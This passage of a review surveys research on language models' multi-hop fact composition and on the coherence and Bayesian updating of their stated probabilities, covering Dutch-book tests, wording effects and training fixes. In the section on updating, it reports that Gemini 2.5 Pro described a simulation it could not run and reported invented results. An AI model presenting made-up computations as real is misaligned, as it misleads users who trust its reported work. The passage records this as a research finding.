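Part of the difficulty lay in the last hop. Given the correct earlier answers, three of these models were right 66 to 68% of the time when they answered it immediately, compared with 85 to 91% for the other hops. But combining the parts also caused errors. When models answered all four parts correctly as separate questions, their immediate answers to the full question were right only about 60% of the time. Written reasoning raised this by 21.9 percentage points, but it made almost no difference when the models had got three of the four parts wrong.

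Longer chains are harder even when a model does not have to remember the facts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) supplied them in documents, either on their own or buried in irrelevant material:

| Hops | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
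| 4 | 76.5% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 38.1% |

Each figure comes from only 21 to 51 attempts. Still, an equal risk of error at every hop does not explain the pattern well. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 92% chance of getting each hop right, it would answer about 66% of five-hop questions correctly, but only 85% of two-hop questions, and it got all 24 of those right. The longer questions probably also contain harder steps, or make it harder to keep track of what to look up next.

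### Telling the causes apart

A model may miss an inference because a fact is absent, because it has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it, or because it cannot combine the facts in the steps available. These causes should produce different results across a set of tests:

| Cause | Completes a passage that states the fact | Answers direct questions about each fact | Answers the two-hop question immediately | Answers it after written reasoning |
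|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is absent | No | No | No | Rarely |
| A fact is stored but not retrieved | Yes | No | No | Often |
| The facts do not combine in one pass | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but fails to retrieve. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For instance, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

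GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without written or hidden reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning reduced that share to 11 or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped models retrieve stored facts rather than guess.

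A model counts as having stored a fact after one success but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions, so some gap between the two is likely. The results for reversed questions are more informative. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. With reasoning, the difference shrank from about nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models. The models could therefore recognise the stored link in both directions, although a multiple-choice question supplies part of what the model has to remember, as with Lucille and the name Gretl.

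Researchers can isolate the combining step by putting all the facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models three people's birth years, followed by three statements that somebody else was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of the later three, a model that guessed among the given years would be right a third of the time. None of the models, which had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but mostly lost this advantage when 500 tokens of other text came first. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or reason, so the result does not carry over to systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol. It does show that the combining step can fail even when nothing has to be retrieved from memory.

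### Enough layers, but the fact is in the wrong place

Finding Boris and then his birthplace takes only two look-ups, which should fit easily into a network with dozens of layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for another explanation by training an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact by itself, but only some of them in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second-hop fact had appeared in the two-hop training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, although it had learned both facts.

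When a model is asked where Anna's partner was born, its lower layers identify the partner as Boris, and its upper layers then have to retrieve his birthplace. But when the model learns as a separate fact that Boris was born in Chile, its lower layers retrieve "Chile" and its upper layers only convert this into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to retrieve Boris's birthplace, and the model identifies Boris too late to use the lower layers that can.

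Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers to look up single facts from the network's internal representations. The model then did much better on the questions it had failed, without seeing any more two-hop examples. It also improved when the lower and upper layers shared parameters and information went through them twice. The original eight-layer network could already answer other two-hop questions, so it had enough layers for the task. Its failure was therefore closer to a problem with retrieving facts within a single pass than to the depth limit in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem.

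Experiments with more data found the same weakness. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions about a held-out group of invented people. But in most settings they almost always failed to give the birthday of a person's friend, even when they could name the friend and knew that friend's birthday. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that larger models get better at finding the bridge (such as the friend) but hardly better at the second hop (such as recalling the friend's birthday).

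Passing information through the same layers twice does not always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested standard and looped transformers on questions whose bridge had appeared in no two-hop training example, and both answered almost none of them. They then designed networks that turn the bridge back into the form of an input token before the second loop, much as if the model had written "Boris" and read it. Two of three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only answers. When a network of this kind was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

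### When more reasoning gives worse answers

Extra text can help a model recall a single fact even if the text is meaningless. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. He and colleagues' argument implies that such filler cannot add depth, because its content does not depend on any earlier calculation. It lets the network do more computation in parallel, which may be enough to recall a fact but is not enough to track a long series of swaps.

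Relevant facts helped more than filler of the same length. The model gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it facts about the other kings from its own earlier reasoning, with the answer removed. When they gave it filler instead, it named the seventh king.

On the first set of questions, filler helped more as its length increased to 2,048 tokens, then progressively less up to 16,384. With real reasoning, a model may also write down something false and then rely on it. On the first set, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

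Hard questions could produce both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false intermediate fact were still right less often, but the gap was smaller. This is still a correlation, since whatever led the model to the false fact may also have led it to the wrong answer.

### Do explicit belief and belief levels fit?

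A language model may be able to use a fact about Oasis and the Boardwalk club without further reasoning when asked about Oasis, but not when asked about the club, so no single list of explicit beliefs describes the model. Elga and Rayo's access tables describe it better because they list the information available in each situation.

If the model can recall both facts about Anna and Boris, the conclusion that follows from them is an implicit belief, even if the model never works it out. A stored fact that the model cannot recall may be neither explicit nor implicit, because it need not follow from anything the model can use. The distinction between explicit and implicit belief is therefore better at describing failures to combine facts than failures to retrieve them.

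Belief levels count how many times an agent splits into cases, which is the wrong kind of effort to measure here. If the facts about Anna and Boris are written as clauses, unit propagation alone derives the answer, so the answer is in level 0. The conclusion of a five-hop chain would be in level 0 too. The levels also can't explain why Zhang and colleagues' network could combine some pairs of facts but not others of the same form.

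Defining belief levels instead by how much text the model writes before answering may not work, because each level has to contain all the levels below it. The results for long filler and false intermediate facts suggest that a model can lose a correct answer by writing more. Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured whether any of up to 100 attempts gave the right answer, and even on this generous test, very long filler did worse than shorter filler.

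Parikh's procedure with a resource bound fits better, because its answers at a large bound need not include its answers at a small one. A designer can work out the lock agent's answers from the order of the divisions, but someone has to measure a language model's answers at each budget and for each way of asking the question.

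## Do the probabilities that language models state obey the rules of probability?

Researchers test whether a language model's stated probabilities are coherent by asking it about related events, such as an event and its negation, and checking whether the answers obey the rules of probability. They don't need to know whether the events happen. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, reports violations in answers to simple questions about two events. Several studies from 2026 test newer models on larger sets of questions.

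### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using their linear program, which finds the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. They showed each model a stock's daily returns over the past 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked about the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means at least about one standard deviation. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a small fall or a small rise". The model answered each question in a separate session, without seeing its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

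In one case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for 26.1 cents in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the combined event for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

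The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, so making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less, with average Brier penalties per event between 0.197 and 0.216.

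Further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B suggest that the wording of the prompt contributes far more to the incoherence than random variation does. About 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only a little. Adding an irrelevant note, such as one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%, usually increased the incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. If a note like this pulls the answers for both an event and its negation towards 70%, the two answers will add up to more than 100%.

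Relevant information did not always help either. The model became more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when the prompt told it to count the returns itself. A news headline about the company also made it less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in a single question, the incoherence almost disappeared. They tried these variations on only one model, and all their questions were about stock returns.

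### Separate conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared answers from separate conversations with answers from a single one. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 groups of questions about future events, ten for each of three rules. Here are some of Gemini's answers from separate conversations:

| Rule | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
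|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will somebody who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| A stricter condition is never more probable | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Will it control at least 75%? | 80% |
| The same event has the same probability | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

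For almost every combination of model and rule, answers from separate conversations broke the rule in more than half of cases. When the answers came from the same conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma in one case out of 30.

These rates are not comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's profits, because Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation as a violation, however small. They also generated the models' answers with some randomness, which alone can produce small differences. A few of the paired questions also differ slightly in meaning. For example, a court can "block" a restriction temporarily without deciding to "strike it down". But randomness and imprecise wording cannot easily explain a gap as large as the one between 60% and 80% in the table.

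Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the elementary rules but have nothing that connects one conversation to another. The improvement within a conversation fits this conclusion, but consistency is much easier there. When its earlier answer of 50% is in the conversation, a model only has to subtract it from 100%. A developer could use this by always asking related questions together, as in the experiment with all 14 stock events. But that requires knowing in advance which questions are related, and different users may ask them on different days.

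### Two ways to read one model's probabilities

A probability may also depend on how an experimenter obtains it from the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared two methods on Qwen3.8-27B. One takes the probabilities the network gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token, and the other asks the model to write a number. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text.

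Their 160 items each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 items, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 asked whether a medical study supports the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to its research question. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions:

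| | Jev | Qwen, next-token probability | Qwen, written probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the two answers' sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

For a pair like this, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked is half the distance, or about 3, 15 and 6 cents. The two methods also gave errors in opposite directions for the same network. Qwen tended to reject both a statement and its negation when judged by its next-token probabilities. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, it gave an average probability of 0.11 to "it does" and 0.42 to "it does not". When judged by its written probabilities, it more often accepted both.

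Jev came closest to coherence on these pairs, and its errors were mostly in uncertain cases. The sum of its two answers differed from 1 by an average of 0.142 when the first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, but by 0.018 when that answer was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. But Jev gave each label too high a probability when asked about it alone, averaging 0.38 instead of one third, so the three probabilities added up to 1.14. A program that used them as a distribution over the labels would count 14% too much probability. When Jev has to choose among all three labels in one question, its probabilities add up to 1, but they differ from its separate answers by an average of 0.09.

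Li and colleagues turned off Qwen's written reasoning, so their results may not hold for a model that reasons before it answers. They also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. The results for Qwen still show that a single measurement cannot establish how incoherent a model's beliefs are. Smolin and Wilder's experiments with 16 kinds of answer suggested that contradictory outputs may come from one underlying estimate expressed on different scales.

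### Why the wording can change the answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Dragonevskiy proves that even perfect prediction can make a model's credence in a statement depend on the style of the question. The proof uses a simple collection of texts by two authors who disagree:

1. The authors write equally often. One always asserts a statement φ and the other always denies it.
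2. Each author has a preferred style, which he uses with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Otherwise he uses the other author's style. The number ρ is above 0 and at most 1, and measures how closely style is tied to author.
3. By Bayes' rule, a text in the first author's preferred style comes from him with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The best prediction therefore gives φ a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in that style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the other.

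If ρ is 0.6, these probabilities are 80% and 20%. A bettor can ask in the first style and sell the model a ticket on φ for 80 cents, then ask in the second style and buy one from it for 20 cents. The payouts cancel whether or not φ is true, so the bettor keeps 60 cents. In general, the bettor makes ρ dollars from selling one ticket and buying one, or ρ/2 per dollar staked.

More text or a larger network would not remove the difference, because 80% and 20% are the correct predictions for these texts. Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is making no mistake in this respect, since style is evidence about who is writing. But the user of a finished system chooses the style, he replies, and that choice is not evidence about whether φ is true. The model has learned to predict what an author would write, while the user wants to know how likely the statement is to be true. Ordinary training to predict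 text never compares the model's probabilities for the same statement in two styles, so it does nothing to make them agree.

The argument covers only differences between styles. Within either style, the model's probabilities for φ and its negation add up to 1, so the argument does not explain why a model would reject both in the same style. It also leaves out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could reduce or increase the difference between styles.

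Dragonevskiy also measured the effect in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The bettor could ask about the same fact in Russian, as a yes-or-no question, and in English, as a choice between true and false. The average guaranteed profit was $0.15 per dollar staked for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which means its two answers differed by about 30 percentage points. The profit was $0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter version and $0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter version, so larger models were not always more consistent.

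The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But for mountain heights and river lengths, the typical profit from bets on rewordings and negations was 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. The model apparently gave confident but opposite answers to equivalent questions about facts it had not learned well.

This evidence is weaker than the proof. Dragonevskiy's planned measure, the median incoherence within a single format, was at most 0.024 in every model. He had planned to abandon the project if it was below 0.05, and he compared formats only after seeing this result. The paper is also a single-author preprint that covers only small models.

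### Updating on evidence

A coherent agent also has to change its credences by the right amount when it learns something. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so the models could not rely on remembered facts. The prompt stated the initial probability of each protein, how its properties varied and what the experiments found. The model had to work out the new probabilities.

In one simple example, there were four equally likely proteins and one measurement. The measured value had a probability density of 0.354 for one protein, about 0.012 for another and almost zero for the other two. The first protein's new probability is therefore

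0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.

Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it a probability of only 0.643. With reasoning, it gave exactly 0.967.

The full test used eight proteins and up to six experiments, which the model chose itself. Without reasoning, all five models ended with an average probability for the correct protein at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that also chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were mostly slips in arithmetic or answers cut off before the calculation was finished. Models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct result, which would add a lot of computation for an agent that has to update repeatedly.

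A harder version had no exact formula, so the natural method was to simulate many proteins and count the results. Here are Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one example after two experiments:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
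| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

When Gemini could only reason, it chose the right method but could not run a simulation. It described one anyway and reported invented results. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it used rough approximations and gave two proteins a probability of zero. Those zeros are a serious mistake in a series of experiments, because conditioning can never raise a credence of zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right answer.

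Gemini's four probabilities add up to 100% in every version, so a bettor who saw only those numbers could not use them to guarantee a profit. Testing whether a model's probabilities are coherent at one moment can therefore miss a very large error in how it updates them.

### The martingale test

Another test needs no correct answer to compare with. A coherent agent's expected next credence equals its present one, just as a good heuristic estimator should not expect its estimate to change. A sequence of credences with this property is called a martingale. If cₙ is the agent's credence after n pieces of evidence, the condition is

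expected value of cₙ₊₁, given the first n pieces of evidence = cₙ.

The lock agent's estimates satisfy it. Before any division, the agent's credence that 8,051 is prime is 0.11. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the number being divisible by 2. Finding that the number is divisible would lower the credence to 0, and finding that it isn't would raise the credence to 0.22. The average of 0 and 0.22 is 0.11, the agent's original credence.

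Researchers can apply the test to a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly and adding each answer to its input. The model draws every answer from its own probabilities, so its answers should not change those probabilities on average. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 60%. If answering A would raise this to 65%, then giving another answer should lower it to an average of 52.5%, because 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 52.5 = 60.

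Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes reported in 2024 that language models failed this test on artificial tasks, such as continuing a series of random numbers. They concluded that the way models learn from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian in general. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with multiple-choice questions. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

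A model's answers can settle down without the model reaching a better belief. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues used its long-run answers. A procedure can pass the test perfectly without using the question. If it assigns each option a probability equal to the share of earlier answers that chose it, its expected next probabilities always equal its present ones.

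Kim and colleagues tried two repairs. First, they obtained five answers in the ordinary way and put them in the prompt before the repeated answering began. This reduced the drift and restored Llama's accuracy to 78%. Second, they trained the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones, which reduced the drift further. With both repairs, accuracy was 77%, and the average gap between Llama's probabilities and its actual success rates fell from 0.107 to 0.067 on the common-sense questions. But on school science questions, the trained model had a larger gap than the original when the prompt contained only one earlier answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as necessary for a Bayesian interpretation but not enough to make a model's probabilities reliable.

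### Training against a bettor

The guaranteed profit can also serve as a penalty during training. Andrews and Sarkar suggest this because a program can calculate the profit without knowing which events will happen. Dragonevskiy tried it on Qwen2.5 1.5B. For each statement, the penalty was the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting on the statement and its negation, or on two versions of the same question. Later runs also included the Brier penalty that Dragonevskiy added when some early ones lost accuracy. The table gives average results on statements that were not in the training data:

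| Training | Profit from two versions of a question | Profit from a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 0.237 |
| Correct answers only | 0.116 | 0.282 |
| Correct answers and Brier penalty | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| Correct answers, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.041 | 0.0015 |

Training on correct answers alone slightly increased both kinds of incoherence, even though it raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83%. The Brier penalty helped with negations but not with rewordings. The profit from rewordings fell only when the bettor was added, and accuracy was then 85%. In a similar experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the profit from rewordings fell by half.

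In these experiments a formula calculated the best bet, but a bettor for ordinary text would have to find it. Dragonevskiy therefore also trained a small network to choose among eight possible bets. Four could guarantee a profit when the model was incoherent, and the other four were decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. Without being told which were which, the network learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine bets, up from about half at the start.

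The method was less reliable on Qwen2.5 7B. It removed almost all the incoherence between statements and their negations, but in one of four runs the model ended up barely better than chance on factual questions. This did not happen in four more runs with different settings, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved.

Low incoherence can also be misleading, since a model may be certain, coherent and wrong. Dragonevskiy found that the original 7-billion-parameter model was close to certain on almost every question, including those about invented people and things. Extreme confidence therefore explains at least part of its low incoherence within a single format. Some of the failed training runs on the smaller model produced the same kind of coherence, while others produced models that gave everything a credence of about 0.5.

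An easier repair is to leave the model unchanged and move its answers to the nearest coherent credences. Dragonevskiy tried this on 412 statements. It raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 61% for statements paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50% to 47% for rewordings. The drop is consistent with the theorem that coherent credences can always improve on incoherent ones, because the theorem concerns penalties such as the Brier score. A small change that lowers the total penalty can still move an answer to the wrong side of 0.5.

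### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Developers can also train a model to imitate an agent that updates correctly. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's choices depend on fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

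Earlier researchers had trained one version of the model on the flights the user actually preferred, and another on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the choices seen so far. The original model agreed with the Bayesian program's best choice at close to the 33% rate expected from guessing. The version trained on the user's real preferences agreed 69% of the time, and the version trained on the program's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. A likely reason for the difference between the two trained versions is that the user's real choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, whereas the program recommends only what the evidence supports.

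The model trained on the program's recommendations also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The other version gave them 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to look inside each network for the Bayesian program's credences about the user's preferences. The probes recovered these credences more accurately from the model trained on the program's recommendations. When the researchers transferred that model's internal representation of the credences to the other version, the other version agreed with the program more often, though still less often than the model the representation came from. This is evidence that the training changed something the model uses to choose a flight. The experiment tested updating on only one narrow task and did not check whether the model would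 recommend the same flight if the user described the options differently.
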